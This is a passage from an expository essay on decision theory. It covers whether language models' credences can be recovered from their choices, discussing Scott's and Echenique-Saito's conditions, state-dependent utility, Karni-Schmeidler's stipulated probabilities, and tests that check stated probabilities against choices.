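An experimenter may also mistake gaps in a person's preferences for inconsistency. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi allowed some options to be incomparable, and so could explain Allais's choices without a violation of independence. If a person finds the safe and risky options incomparable in both of Allais's choices, she can take the safe one in the first and the risky one in the second without contradicting herself.

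### Bounds from a few choices

When a model does have preferences, a few of them already limit its credences, as four choices limited Nora's. Let q be the proposition that a parcel will arrive on Friday. A model prefers a bet on q to a 60% chance of the same prize, and prefers a 70% chance to the bet on q. Its credence in q must then satisfy

0.6 < P(q) < 0.7

assuming that the model takes the stated chances at face value. These two choices don't tell us whether its credence is 0.61 or 0.69.

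Preferences about other propositions can narrow the interval. Suppose we have found in the same way that the model's credence in a Thursday arrival is between 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose it also prefers an 85% chance of the prize to a bet that the parcel will arrive on Thursday or Friday, so its credences in the two days add up to less than 0.85. Since its credence in Thursday is more than 0.2, its credence in Friday must be less than 0.65, although we never offered it a 65% chance of the prize.

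The model may have a precise credence that we haven't finished measuring, or it may have no preference between the bet and any chance between 60% and 65%, in which case there is nothing more to measure. Raising the stated chance slightly can help us tell which is true. If the model seems to have no preference between the bet and a 62% chance, we offer it 63%. A model with a credence of exactly 0.62 should now prefer the 63% chance to the bet.

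These bounds are easy to calculate because every bet has the same prize. We learn much less from a finite set of choices when we also have to estimate the utilities of several outcomes. Helzner simulated agents that maximize expected utility with some noise, then tried to recover their credences, utilities and *sensitivity*, meaning how reliably they pick the option with the higher expected utility. He could estimate sensitivity fairly well from 25 or 50 choices, but he could barely estimate the credences and utilities, because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other.

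Choices between lotteries with stated probabilities should help, since they depend on utilities but not on credences. Helzner could recover the utilities exactly from unlimited choices of this kind. But when he replaced half of an agent's 50 choices with them, the range of plausible utilities shrank by less than 1%. So we might learn that a model chooses roughly as expected utility theory requires and still know little about its beliefs.

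### A ranking that no credences fit

Collecting more comparisons doesn't guarantee that any credences will fit them. Konek describes Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's example of a ranking that no probability function fits. It involves five possible worlds, which we can treat as the possible results of a race, each won by a different horse: Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood or Elm. Suppose all bets have the same prize, and a man has these four preferences.

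| He prefers a bet on | To a bet on |
|---|---|
| Dogwood | Ash or Cedar |
| Birch or Cedar | Ash or Dogwood |
| Ash or Elm | Cedar or Dogwood |
| Ash, Cedar or Dogwood | Birch or Elm |

If each horse's initial stands for his credence that it will win, the first three preferences require

D > A + C

B + C > A + D

A + E > C + D

Adding these up and cancelling what appears on both sides gives B + E > A + C + D, but the fourth preference requires the opposite.

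The usual checks would not detect this problem, because the man's ranking of bets can be complete and transitive and can satisfy the condition that adding the same horse to both bets never changes which one he prefers.

A small bias is enough to produce such a ranking. Suppose a model's credences are 3/28 for Ash, 6/28 for Birch, 4/28 for Cedar, 7/28 for Dogwood and 8/28 for Elm. The two bets in each row of the table are then tied. If something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, breaks the ties in the way the table shows, no credences will fit the model's choices, even though it started with coherent ones. If a coin toss settled each tie, this pattern or its reverse, which no credences fit either, would occur one time in eight.

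In 1964, Dana Scott published a condition that excludes every case of this kind. It applies to two equally long lists of events in which the same number of events occur whatever happens. If every event in the first list is at least as probable as the event in the same position in the second, then the two events in each position must be equally probable.

The preferences in the table violate this condition. Ash, Cedar and Dogwood appear twice in each column, and Birch and Elm appear once in each. Someone who held all four bets on the left would win as many prizes as someone who held all four on the right, so nobody should prefer the left-hand bet in every row. Bjorndahl and Halpern's cancellation axiom applies the same idea to acts.

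Scott proved that a complete ranking of finitely many events matches some probability function exactly when it satisfies his condition and two undemanding ones: no event ranks below an impossible event, and a certain event ranks above an impossible one.

### Extending an incomplete ordering

Humans don't have rich orderings either. Few people could rank every possible bet on five horses, and nobody could rank every proposition in an atomless algebra. If credences required a rich ordering, people would have no credences, so it would be unfair to hold language models to that standard.

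Jeffrey and Joyce instead ask whether an agent *could* fill in the missing comparisons without contradiction. For rankings of finitely many events, Scott's condition makes this requirement precise. Konek proves that if an incomplete ranking satisfies Scott's condition and the two undemanding conditions, at least one probability function agrees with it. Whenever the ranking puts one event above another, the function gives the first a higher probability, and it also supplies the missing comparisons.

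However, there are usually many such functions, so we get a set of credence functions instead of one. In the example of the three doors, your credence in door a could be anything between 1/3 and 1, and your credence in b could be anything up to 1/2. Every function in the set makes "a or c" more probable than "b or c", but only some make a more probable than "b or c", and your ranking gives us no way to decide between them.

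Konek describes a standard slightly stricter than the absence of contradictions, under which an agent must already accept every comparison that all the fitting functions agree on. Suppose a model ranks a above b but has no preference between bets on "a or c" and "b or c". Its ranking can be extended coherently, but the model fails this stricter standard.

A model can also easily avoid contradictions by having very few preferences. If its only preference were for a guaranteed prize over no prize, its ordering would be coherently extendable, and every credence function would fit it. We learn something about a model's beliefs from its passing the test only if the credence functions that fit its ordering are reasonably close together.

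### Echenique and Saito's condition

Scott's condition covers bets with a single prize. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a condition for finite sets of choices that involve different amounts of money. In their setup, the agent receives a budget and buys tokens, each of which pays $1 in one state and nothing in the others. The experimenter then changes the prices and the budget and has the agent buy again.

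Suppose two models buy "rain tokens", which pay if it rains tomorrow, and "dry tokens", which pay if it doesn't.

| | Price of a rain token | Price of a dry token | Budget | Rain tokens bought | Dry tokens bought | Credence in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, problem 1 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $12 | 18 | 8 | at least 0.4 |
| First model, problem 2 | $0.60 | $0.40 | $24 | 16 | 36 | at most 0.6 |
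| Second model, problem 1 | $0.60 | $0.40 | $12 | 14 | 9 | at least 0.6 |
| Second model, problem 2 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $24 | 12 | 32 | at most 0.4 |

The last column assumes that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. An agent like this has no reason to hold more rain tokens than dry ones unless rain is likely enough to justify the price. The ratio of its credences, rain to dry, must be at least as high as the ratio of the prices. When it buys more dry tokens, the ratio of its credences must be at most the ratio of the prices. If p₁ and p₂ are the prices in the two problems, an agent that buys more rain tokens in the first and more dry tokens in the second must therefore satisfy

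p₁(rain)/p₁(dry) ≤ P(rain)/P(dry) ≤ p₂(rain)/p₂(dry)

Any credence in rain between 0.4 and 0.6 satisfies this for the first model. No credence satisfies it for the second.

The second model's choices are still consistent in a weaker sense. Its purchase in problem 2 would have cost $20 at the prices in problem 1, where it had only $12, so it didn't reject that purchase when it chose the smaller one. Some utility function over combinations of tokens fits both choices, but no expected utility function with a single credence in rain and diminishing gains from money does.

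Echenique and Saito's general condition works for any number of states and problems. We list pairs of purchases in which the first number of tokens is larger than the second. The pairs can compare different states and different problems, but across the list each state must appear in first place as often as in second place, and so must each problem. We then divide the price of the first token in each pair by the price of the second and multiply the results. The product must be at most 1 for every such list. The second model fails this condition, because pairing 14 rain tokens with 9 dry ones and 32 dry tokens with 12 rain ones gives 0.6/0.4 × 0.6/0.4 = 2.25.

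They proved that a set of choices satisfies this condition exactly when some credence function and some utility function together make every choice optimal. The credence function must give each state a positive probability, and the utility function must be of the kind assumed above. The agent doesn't have to rank impossible acts or divide events without end, and a computer can check the condition efficiently. But the outcomes must be amounts of money, an agent that enjoys risk may fail the condition, and the choices usually fit a range of credences rather than a single set.

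### Training models to satisfy the condition

In February 2026, Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposed using this condition to train language models. A program would generate token-buying problems, collect the model's answers and calculate a penalty for violations, and training would reduce that penalty. Nobody would have to know the right answers or decide what the model should believe. Conflicting choices on reworded versions of the same problem would also count as violations.

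Andrews's August version defines the penalty by relaxing the condition. One purchase counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after we multiply it by a number e, which is at most 1. The penalty is 1 − E, where E is the largest e at which the choices satisfy the relaxed condition. For the second model in the table, E is 9/14, so the penalty is about 0.36. If the model had bought almost equal numbers of tokens in problem 1, the penalty would have been close to zero.

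This suggests that training could succeed without producing informative choices. A model that always buys equal numbers of rain and dry tokens satisfies the condition perfectly. But its choices fit any credence in rain strictly between 0 and 1, given enough risk aversion, so we would learn nothing about its beliefs. Andrews stresses that coherence isn't enough for good behaviour and that the penalty should complement other training signals. For example, a developer could also reward accurate forecasts.

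Andrews wrote in February that there appeared to be no direct tests of subjective expected utility on language models' choices. In August, after Helzner's study came out, he narrowed the claim to *revealed-preference* tests, which, like Echenique and Saito's, check the choices themselves without assuming a particular model of noise. This narrower claim still appears to be true in October 2026.

Helzner's study comes closest to an exception. He gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet two tasks, choosing insurance claims to investigate and choosing between gambles on Ellsberg-style urns, and collected 300 choices at each of five temperatures. In the insurance task, GPT-4o's sensitivity to expected utility almost certainly fell as the temperature rose. But his method assumes that the models have credences and utilities, and it allows almost any pattern of credences across the 30 claims or gambles.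 He notes that it can't test for ambiguity aversion, so it wouldn't show whether a single credence function fits the urn choices.

Other experiments with similar tasks don't test the condition either. The investments that Buchanan and Foster described involved no states. Yiting Chen and colleagues asked only whether some utility function could account for GPT-3.5's budget choices. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 out of 1 in every domain, but the second model in the table would score 1 on the same measure.

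An experiment on language models would be practical, since Dembo and colleagues have already run a closely related test on people. They mostly assumed equal credences in the three states, and allowing unequal ones made little difference to how well expected utility fitted people's choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that theories of revealed preference assume a single agent with explicit budgets, and that results for language models vary with the prompt, the model and its version. An experimenter can state the budgets in the prompt. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role throughout each batch of questions, so that its choices can reasonably be treated as one agent's.

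## Why state-dependent utility leaves credences undetermined

Suppose a language model satisfied all of Savage's postulates, including the structural ones. Savage's theorem would then give it a single credence function, but only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. If we allow *state-dependent utility*, where the same outcome can be worth more in some states than in others, many other credence functions fit the same preferences equally well.

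The economist Robert Aumann described the standard example in a letter to Savage, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) develops it in detail. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result. But money might not have the same value to him if she died.

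### Two credence functions for the same bets

Suppose Mr. Smith is indifferent between winning $100 if his wife's operation succeeds and winning $100 if it fails, and likewise for every other prize. By Savage's method, his credence in success is 1/2. But he would bet the same way if his credence in failure were 2/3 and money would matter half as much to him after his wife's death. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) uses these numbers, with utilities multiplied by 3/2 in one state and 3/4 in the other.

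| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| First description: credence | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First description: utility of $100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second description: credence | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second description: utility of $100 | 150 | 75 |

Credence times the utility of $100 is 50 in both states under both descriptions, so every bet has the same expected utility under either description. For example, a bet that pays $100 on success and $40 on failure has an expected utility of 50 + 20 = 70.

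In general, we can choose any positive factor kₛ for each state s, multiply the state's probability by it and divide the utilities in that state by it. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so we also divide them by K, the sum of kₛP(s) over all states:

P′(s) = kₛP(s) / K

u′ₛ(x) = u(x) / kₛ

The factors cancel, and the expected utility of every act f becomes EU(f)/K. Since K is the same for every act, the ranking doesn't change. For Mr. Smith, the factors are 1 for success and 2 for failure, so K is 1.5. (The table also multiplies all the utilities by 1.5, which makes the expected utilities equal as well as their order.)

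We can give success any credence strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing other factors. Observing more bets won't determine the credence, because the two descriptions imply the same preferences over every possible bet. Jeffrey's theorem also allows many credence functions, but they come from a different transformation, which is unavailable when desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

The problem comes from how much difference a prize makes to Mr. Smith in each state, not from how miserable he would be if his wife died. If we subtract 1,000 from all his utilities in the state where she dies, every act loses the same amount, and his credences can stay as they were.

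### What the third and fourth postulates exclude

Savage's P3 requires stable tastes, and P4 requires that prize size not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. These axioms seem designed to exclude cases like this one, and they do exclude some. Baccelli considers two other ways Mr. Smith might react to his wife's death.

- **He becomes cautious.** The utility of x dollars is x if she lives and √x if she dies, and his credence in each is 1/2. Compare a bet on her death with a bet that she lives and he also draws one particular ticket out of five, which has a probability of 0.1. With a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. With a prize of $9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9. The better bet depends on the prize, which violates P4.
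- **He becomes an ascetic.** The utility of x dollars is x if she lives and −x if she dies, and his credence in her death is 1/3. He prefers $1 to nothing overall but would prefer nothing if she died, which violates P3. A dollar bet on her death is worth −1/3, less than a bet that can never pay, so Savage's method would rank her death below an impossible event.

But if money merely matters half as much to Mr. Smith after her death, he violates neither postulate. He still prefers more money to less in both states, and the size of the prize never changes which event he would rather bet on. No axiom about preferences could distinguish the two descriptions in the table, because they describe the same preferences.

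P3 and P4 guarantee that a utility function that is the same in every state would fit the agent's preferences, but not that the agent values each outcome the same in every state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls state-independence a "convention" that the axioms don't imply. Savage's credence function is unique only if we adopt this convention.

An agent can even satisfy the postulates while the theorem assigns zero credence to something she expects. Baccelli's earlier paper describes a political expert who believes a particular candidate will win an election. She thinks his victory would be so disastrous that no prize would matter to her if he won. She therefore refuses to give up anything for a bet on him, as if she were certain he would lose. P3 doesn't apply to events that the agent seems to treat as practically impossible, so her behaviour doesn't violate it.

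In 1990, the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that the convention can matter even when nobody's life is at stake. Their example uses two currencies. In a version with round numbers, a trader is sure that a dollar will be worth either one euro or half a euro tomorrow. She is indifferent between receiving $100 if the first rate holds and receiving $100 if the second does, and her utility is proportional to the amount of money.

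An experimenter who works in dollars concludes that the agent's credence in each exchange rate is 1/2. But an experimenter who works in euros finds that she is indifferent between getting €100 if the first rate holds and €50 if the second does, and concludes that her credence in the first rate is 1/3. Her preferences satisfy P3 and P4 in both currencies. Each experimenter assumes that one unit of their currency is worth the same to her at both rates, and because the rates differ, at most one of these assumptions can be true.

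Ramsey's neutral propositions don't solve the problem either. If we call a proposition neutral whenever swapping the prizes makes no difference to Mr. Smith, the success of his operation qualifies, although his credence in it may be 1/3. If we instead require that the proposition's truth make no difference to the value of any prize, we can't tell from his bets whether the requirement is met. As Baccelli puts it, imposing this requirement amounts to assuming that the problem has been solved.

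### Stipulating the probabilities

Aumann and the statistician Frank Anscombe published a simpler version of Savage's theorem in 1963, in which the outcomes of acts are lotteries with stated chances. Mr. Smith could then compare "$50 if the operation fails" with "a 50% chance of $100 if the operation fails". Such choices measure how the utility of money increases within one state. But multiplying all his utilities in that state by 3/4 wouldn't change these choices, so we still can't compare the value of $100 across states, and Anscombe and Aumann need Savage's convention too.

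In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) explain that preferences over acts of this kind give us only the product of a credence and a utility for each prize in each state. We can divide that product between the two in many ways, so Karni and Schmeidler add a second preference ordering, over lotteries that stipulate the chance of each state as well as the prize.

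Their example is a football fan who can watch a game in an open stadium or on television. Before he hears the weather forecast, he can say what he would do if it gave a 15% chance of rain. He might decide to watch on television unless the forecast chance of rain is below 10%.

We can use this threshold to work out how his values depend on the weather. Suppose he is indifferent between the stadium and television when the chance of rain is 10%. If the stadium is better than television by an amount a when it is dry, and worse by b when it rains, then 0.9a = 0.1b, so b is nine times a. If he is still indifferent when he hasn't heard a forecast, his credence in rain must be 10%. If he strictly prefers the stadium, his credence must be lower.

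We could measure Mr. Smith's credence in the same way, by asking how he would bet if the chance of success were 1/3. If he would be indifferent between winning $100 on success and winning $100 on failure, money must matter half as much to him after his wife's death. Since he is also indifferent between the actual bets, his credence in success is 1/3.

The method depends on a consistency axiom. If two acts differ only in what happens when it rains, the fan must rank them the same way whatever chance of rain we stipulate, as long as every state has a nonzero chance. He must also compare lotteries with different chances of rain, and even compare being in the stadium while it rains with being at home while the sun shines. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine anyone facing that choice, but reply that people make somewhat similar ones, such as when a traveller cancels a flight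 in bad weather and goes by land, which changes his chances of survival. They also point out that critics object to Savage's constant acts for the same reason.

In each state, the agent must also care about at least one difference between prizes. Otherwise, as with the political expert, we can't tell whether she ignores the prizes because she thinks the state is impossible or because they would no longer matter to her. If these conditions hold, the credences are unique. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalizes the result, again using two preference orderings that must agree within each state.

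A related system in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) requires an agent's actual preferences to be consistent with its preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. But *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that the choice of this distribution is arbitrary and that the resulting credences need not be unique. This is partly because the rescaling argument also applies to the hypothetical preferences, so we can't tell from them whether the agent is using the probabilities we stipulated. The same paper finds that Karni and Schmeidler's original system gives unique credences. These can differ from Anscombe and Aumann's even when a state-independent utility function would fit, and the paper argues that in such cases Karni and Schmeidler's are the agent's real beliefs.

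This solution doesn't derive beliefs from choices alone. It relies on Mr. Smith's preferences about stipulated chances of success, which are hypothetical because he can't choose what the chance is. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices.

### Agents who can influence the state

In 1961, the economist Jacques Drèze proposed studying agents whose acts affect which state occurs. Economists call this *moral hazard*. For example, a man with fire insurance may be less careful with candles.

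Suppose some of Mr. Smith's acts would raise his credence in success from 1/2 to 3/4. With the same factors as before, 1 for success and 2 for failure, K is 1.5 for acts that leave the chances even and 1.25 for acts that improve them. An act that leaves the chances even and has an expected utility of 10 now gets 10/1.5, or about 6.7. An act that improves the chances and has an expected utility of 9 gets 9/1.25, or 7.2. The second act now ranks higher although he prefers the first, so the new credences and utilities no longer fit his preferences.

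Baccelli proves more generally that only one set of credences fits if the agent's acts produce enough different probability distributions over the states, which with two states means at least two. The proof assumes that influencing the state doesn't itself lower the agent's utility, or always lowers it by the same amount. It also assumes that the value of a prize in a given state doesn't depend on which act produced it. If the value did depend on the act, we could choose new factors for every act, and the credences would again be undetermined.

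Drèze held that we can separate credences from state-dependent utilities only when the agent has such influence. Baccelli disagrees, using the maxmin theory that accounts for Ellsberg's choices. A maxmin agent evaluates each act with whichever of her credence functions gives it the lowest expected utility, so she uses different probabilities for different acts even though she can't influence anything. If these probabilities vary enough, her preferences determine a unique set of credence functions. Oddly, this means we can sometimes learn more about the beliefs of an agent who violates expected utility theory than about those of one who obeys it. But the set may also reflect her dislike of uncertainty, so it isn't a pure measure of belief.

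### Describing outcomes more finely, or accepting the convention

Savage's remedy for unstable tastes was to describe outcomes in more detail. Instead of "$100", Mr. Smith's outcomes would be "$100 and a living wife" and "$100 and a dead wife". It is much more plausible that these have the same value whenever they occur. But Savage's theorem then requires Mr. Smith to rank an act that gives him $100 and a living wife even if the operation kills her. So this remedy, much like Karni and Schmeidler's, depends on preferences about situations that can't arise.

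If we only want to predict what Mr. Smith will bet on, we could instead treat state-independence as a convention, like the zero on the Celsius scale, because both descriptions give the same predictions. But if his wife would agree to the operation at a 1/2 chance of success but not at 1/3, she needs to know which credence is his. Anyone who consults a language model as an expert likewise needs to know which credence is the model's.

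### A test that allows state-dependent utility

We can at least test whether an agent's choices fit expected utility with state-dependent utilities. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives a weaker version of its original condition for this test. The weaker condition compares only purchases of the same token in different problems, whereas the original also compares purchases across states, such as 14 rain tokens with 9 dry ones.

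Suppose a model buys tokens as follows.

| | Price of a rain token | Price of a dry token | Rain tokens bought | Dry tokens bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | $0.60 | $0.40 | 14 | 9 |
| Problem 2 | $0.40 | $0.60 | 15 | 30 |

Like the second model in the earlier token example, this model fails the original condition because, if money has the same utility in both states, the model's credence in rain would have to be both at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. But it passes the weaker condition, because it buys more of both tokens in problem 2, which had a larger budget. It might be behaving like someone who needs $14 for a taxi if it rains and has little use for any more.

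We can't infer anything about an agent's credences from the fact that it passes the weaker test. Passing guarantees a separate utility function for each state, and we can produce those functions from any positive credences by choosing suitable utilities.

Even a model that passes the original test has definite bounds on its credences only under Savage's convention. Under that convention, the first model in the earlier token example has a credence in rain between 0.4 and 0.6. But if an extra dollar is worth twice as much to it when it rains, its odds for rain are half as large, and its credence is between 0.25 and about 0.43.

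Andrews suggests the weaker condition as an alternative for training, since a model might reasonably expect to need more money in some states than in others. A developer who used it would allow more kinds of reasonable behaviour, but could no longer derive unique credences from the model's preferences.

### A model that warns about an illness

Suppose a user describes some symptoms, and a model must decide whether to warn that they could indicate a serious illness. (Researchers have used medical decisions to compare models' stated probabilities with their choices.) If it warns a healthy user, it raises a false alarm. If it doesn't warn a user who is ill, it misses a case. Two quite different models could be exactly indifferent:

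| | Credence in illness | Cost of a missed case | Cost of a false alarm | Expected cost of warning | Expected cost of not warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

This is state-dependent utility if we treat "the right advice" and "the wrong advice" as the outcomes. For the first model, getting the advice right matters four times as much when the user is ill as when the user is well. An experimenter who assumes it matters equally in both cases will infer odds of illness four times as high as the model's own.

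| The model's credence in illness | The credence an experimenter would derive |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |

Some kinds of training give us reason to expect a model to become more averse to some errors than to others. People who rate a model's answers will probably penalize a missed heart attack more than an unnecessary trip to the doctor. They may also penalize help with a dangerous request more than an unnecessary refusal. Training that gives one point for any correct answer to a factual question provides no such reason.

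We can't determine what the model learned from unequal ratings alone. It might have learned to treat missed cases as worse, to overestimate the chance of illness, or simply to recommend seeing a doctor. All three could earn the same ratings on the same questions. If the developer also rewarded accurate stated probabilities, overestimating the chance of illness would lower the model's reward in that part of the training. That makes it more likely that the model learned to treat missed cases as worse, but only if it uses the same beliefs when it gives advice as when it states a probability.

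An experimenter can reduce the problem by choosing a prize unrelated to the question. We could offer each model a choice between "a library for a school if the user is ill" and "a library for a school if a fair coin lands heads". If a library is worth the same whether or not this user is ill, the first model in the table should prefer the coin and the second should be indifferent. That assumption seems safe here, and even safer when the question is whether Lima is further south than Darwin.

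It could still fail because of the assistant persona. A model that has learned to sound compassionate might avoid any option that rewards someone for a stranger's illness. We would then measure too low a credence in illness, as we would with the political expert and the candidate she dreaded. To check for this, we could also offer prizes that depend on the user being healthy and see whether the credences in illness and health add up to 1. But a different sum would only show that something is wrong, not what caused it, and the sum will still be 1 if avoiding one bet and favouring its opposite cancel out.

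### Many stipulated cases in fresh conversations

Karni and Schmeidler's method is easier to use with a language model than with a person. We can tell the model that 5% of people with exactly these symptoms have the illness, ask whether it would warn the user, and repeat with 10%, 20% and so on, each time in a fresh conversation. If the model becomes indifferent at 20%, it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it is also indifferent when we give no percentage, its credence in illness is 0.2.

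If we told a person that some symptoms mean a 5% chance of illness, and later that the same symptoms mean a 60% chance, they would stop believing us. A model in a fresh conversation doesn't remember the earlier number, so we can collect thousands of preferences that Karni and Schmeidler had to ask their readers to imagine.

The method separates belief from value only if three conditions hold:

1. **The model accepts the stipulated chance.** It may instead combine the number with what it already associates with the symptoms. Suppose its own credence is 0.1, it always ends up halfway between that and the number we give it, and its real threshold for a warning is 0.2. It will then become indifferent when we say 30%, and we will conclude that a missed case is only about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.
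2. **The number doesn't change the model's values.** A prompt with an exact percentage looks like a textbook exercise, and the model may respond by minimizing the number of errors. Trhlik and colleagues found that a model's trade-offs between outcomes changed with the task it was working on, so this is a real danger.
3. **All the answers belong to one agent.** If we treat each conversation as a separate agent, we are using one agent's values to derive another's credence. Giving every conversation the same role, as Andrews recommends for his tests, makes this less worrying, and so does starting each one from the same earlier text.

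We can test the first two conditions to some extent. For example, we can present the same chance as a percentage, as 20 patients out of 100, or as the result of a laboratory test, and check whether the threshold stays the same. We can also change how bad an unnecessary visit to the doctor is. If the prompt says it is now twice as bad in every respect, a threshold of 0.2 should rise to 1/3.

Passing these checks would be good evidence, but not proof, that we had separated the model's beliefs from its values. A model could adopt the stipulated chances perfectly and still value outcomes differently when the prompt states no chances, and we couldn't detect that by testing more prompts that do state them.

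### Whether the problem is worse for models than for humans

The rescaling argument applies equally to people and language models, but we know more about people's values from other sources. We can guess that money would mean less to Mr. Smith if his wife died, and that a commuter values $10 about equally whether or not her train is late. We also usually trust people to tell us roughly what matters to them. We have no comparable experience with language models, and a model's account of its values may only repeat what people write. Training may also have led the model to weigh errors differently across thousands of topics, without anyone recording the differences.

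On the other hand, a model has no spouse, health or savings, so many of the usual causes of state-dependent utility are absent. Experimenters can also stipulate chances far more freely than they can with people, and developers can inspect the ratings they used in training. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have levels of risk aversion that they chose. A developer could train one to treat missed cases as four times as bad as false alarms, then check whether its choices under stipulated chances recover that ratio.

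For ordinary factual questions with an unrelated prize, the problem is probably no worse for models than for people, and may be milder. It is probably worse for questions about illness, dangerous requests and the model's own shutdown, because these are the subjects on which training is most likely to have penalized some errors more than others, and we have little independent evidence of how large those penalties are.

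## Testing stated probabilities against choices

A model's choices about whether to warn a patient may fit many combinations of credence and utility. Asking the model for a probability first makes the problem easier. If its answer is a 20% chance that the patient is ill, we treat 0.2 as a hypothesis about its credence and check whether its choices could come from an agent with that credence. This test doesn't require infinitely many preferences or acts that nobody could perform, but it starts from a stated probability, which may only imitate what people write.

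Bryan Wilder of Carnegie Mellon University developed tests of this kind in 2026 with his doctoral student Khurram Yamin and other colleagues. Wilder explains in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that a belief should summarize all the information an agent has about something unknown. Once we know the belief, we should learn nothing more about the truth from the agent's actions.

### A near-rational agent

Savage's agent always picks an act with the highest expected utility, but a language model's choices vary from one sample to the next. The Carnegie Mellon group therefore allows for some noise. Suppose an agent must diagnose a patient as ill, rule out the illness, or defer the decision. If p is its credence that the patient is ill, the expected utility of action a is

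vₐ(p) = p u(a, ill) + (1 − p) u(a, healthy)

A *near-rational* agent picks each action a with some probability qₐ, and chooses these probabilities to maximize

Σₐ qₐ vₐ(p) − C(q)

where C is a strictly convex penalty, which usually makes it worthwhile to spread the choices out a little. If C(q) is T Σₐ qₐ ln qₐ, the agent follows the formula for token probabilities, with expected utilities in place of scores and T as the temperature. Other penalties produce other kinds of noise, and the tests don't assume any particular one.

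They don't assume a particular utility function either. A missed case can be four times as bad as a false alarm, or a quarter as bad. However, they do assume that the utility of an action depends only on whether the patient is ill, not on other details in the prompt, such as the patient's age.

### Whether the choice adds information

If a near-rational agent has the same credence about two patients, it has the same chance of diagnosing each, even if only one is ill. So among patients with the same stated probability, an honest agent's choices can't help us work out who is ill. We can call this condition *sufficiency*.

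Suppose two models each state a probability of 30% for the same 200 patients, of whom 60 are ill.

| | Ill patients diagnosed | Healthy patients diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 15 of 60 | 35 of 140 |
| Second model | 40 of 60 | 20 of 140 |

The first model diagnoses a quarter of each group, so its choices add no information beyond the 30%. But 67% of the people the second model diagnoses are ill, compared with 14% of everyone else. Its choices must depend on something in the descriptions that its stated probability leaves out. A strong preference for avoiding missed cases wouldn't explain this, because it would make the model diagnose more people in both groups.

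Prospect theory wouldn't explain it either. An agent that distorts probabilities or gives extra weight to losses still treats two patients alike if it has the same credence about both.

An honest model can fail the test if its utilities depend on the prompt, so the researchers have to exclude such utilities. Suppose a model sincerely believes that every patient has a 30% chance of illness, but thinks that missing a case is worse when the patient is old. It will diagnose old patients more often. If old patients are in fact ill more than 30% of the time and young ones less, its diagnoses will predict illness and it will fail. It would pass if 30% were accurate for both age groups. A failure therefore means either that the stated probability isn't the credence behind the choices or that the model doesn't fit the researchers' description of an agent.

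### Whether choices shift as the probability rises

The other condition is *monotonicity*, which here concerns credences and not the returns on investments that Buchanan and Foster varied. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are better suited to ill patients. Let dₐ be u(a, ill) − u(a, healthy), and let

m(p) = Σₐ qₐ(p) dₐ

where qₐ(p) is how often the model picks action a when its stated probability is p. Monotonicity requires that m(p) never falls as p rises, for at least one set of values dₐ that aren't all equal.

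To see why a near-rational agent satisfies this, take two credences p and p′, with choice probabilities q and q′. At credence p, q must do at least as well as q′, and at p′, q′ must do at least as well as q. When we add these two inequalities, the penalties cancel and we get

(p′ − p)(m(p′) − m(p)) ≥ 0

So if p′ is greater than p, m(p′) can't be less than m(p), and it must be greater if the agent's choice probabilities differ at all between the two credences.

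In the following example, d is 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling out.

| Stated probability | Diagnoses | Defers | Rules out | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.825 |

The model defers most often at intermediate probabilities, which is reasonable. But suppose a model can't defer, and it diagnoses 20% of patients when its stated probability is 0.1, 60% when it is 0.4 and 30% when it is 0.8. No utilities can make diagnosis more attractive at a credence of 0.4 than at both 0.1 and 0.8, so the model fails the test.

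### Why these two conditions are enough

Any near-rational agent that honestly states its credences satisfies both conditions. The group also proves the converse: if a model satisfies both, some near-rational agent with the model's stated credences would produce exactly the same data.

The proof constructs such an agent by setting its credences equal to the model's stated probabilities and having it choose each action as often as the model does at each probability. Given monotonicity, a theorem by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar guarantees that these choices are optimal for some utilities and some convex penalty. The penalty might not be strictly convex, so the converse uses a slightly looser definition of the agent. Given sufficiency, the agent's choices are also related to who is really ill in the same way as the model's.

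These tests resemble the existence part of a representation theorem, except that the credences come from the model's reports and only the utilities and the penalty have to be found. They also avoid much of Herrmann and Levinstein's payment objection. Paying people by the Brier score works only if they want the money, whereas these tests check whether any utilities would make sense of the choices. The tests require an estimate of how often a model makes each choice, which is easy to get by asking the same question in many new conversations.

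### Four medical tasks

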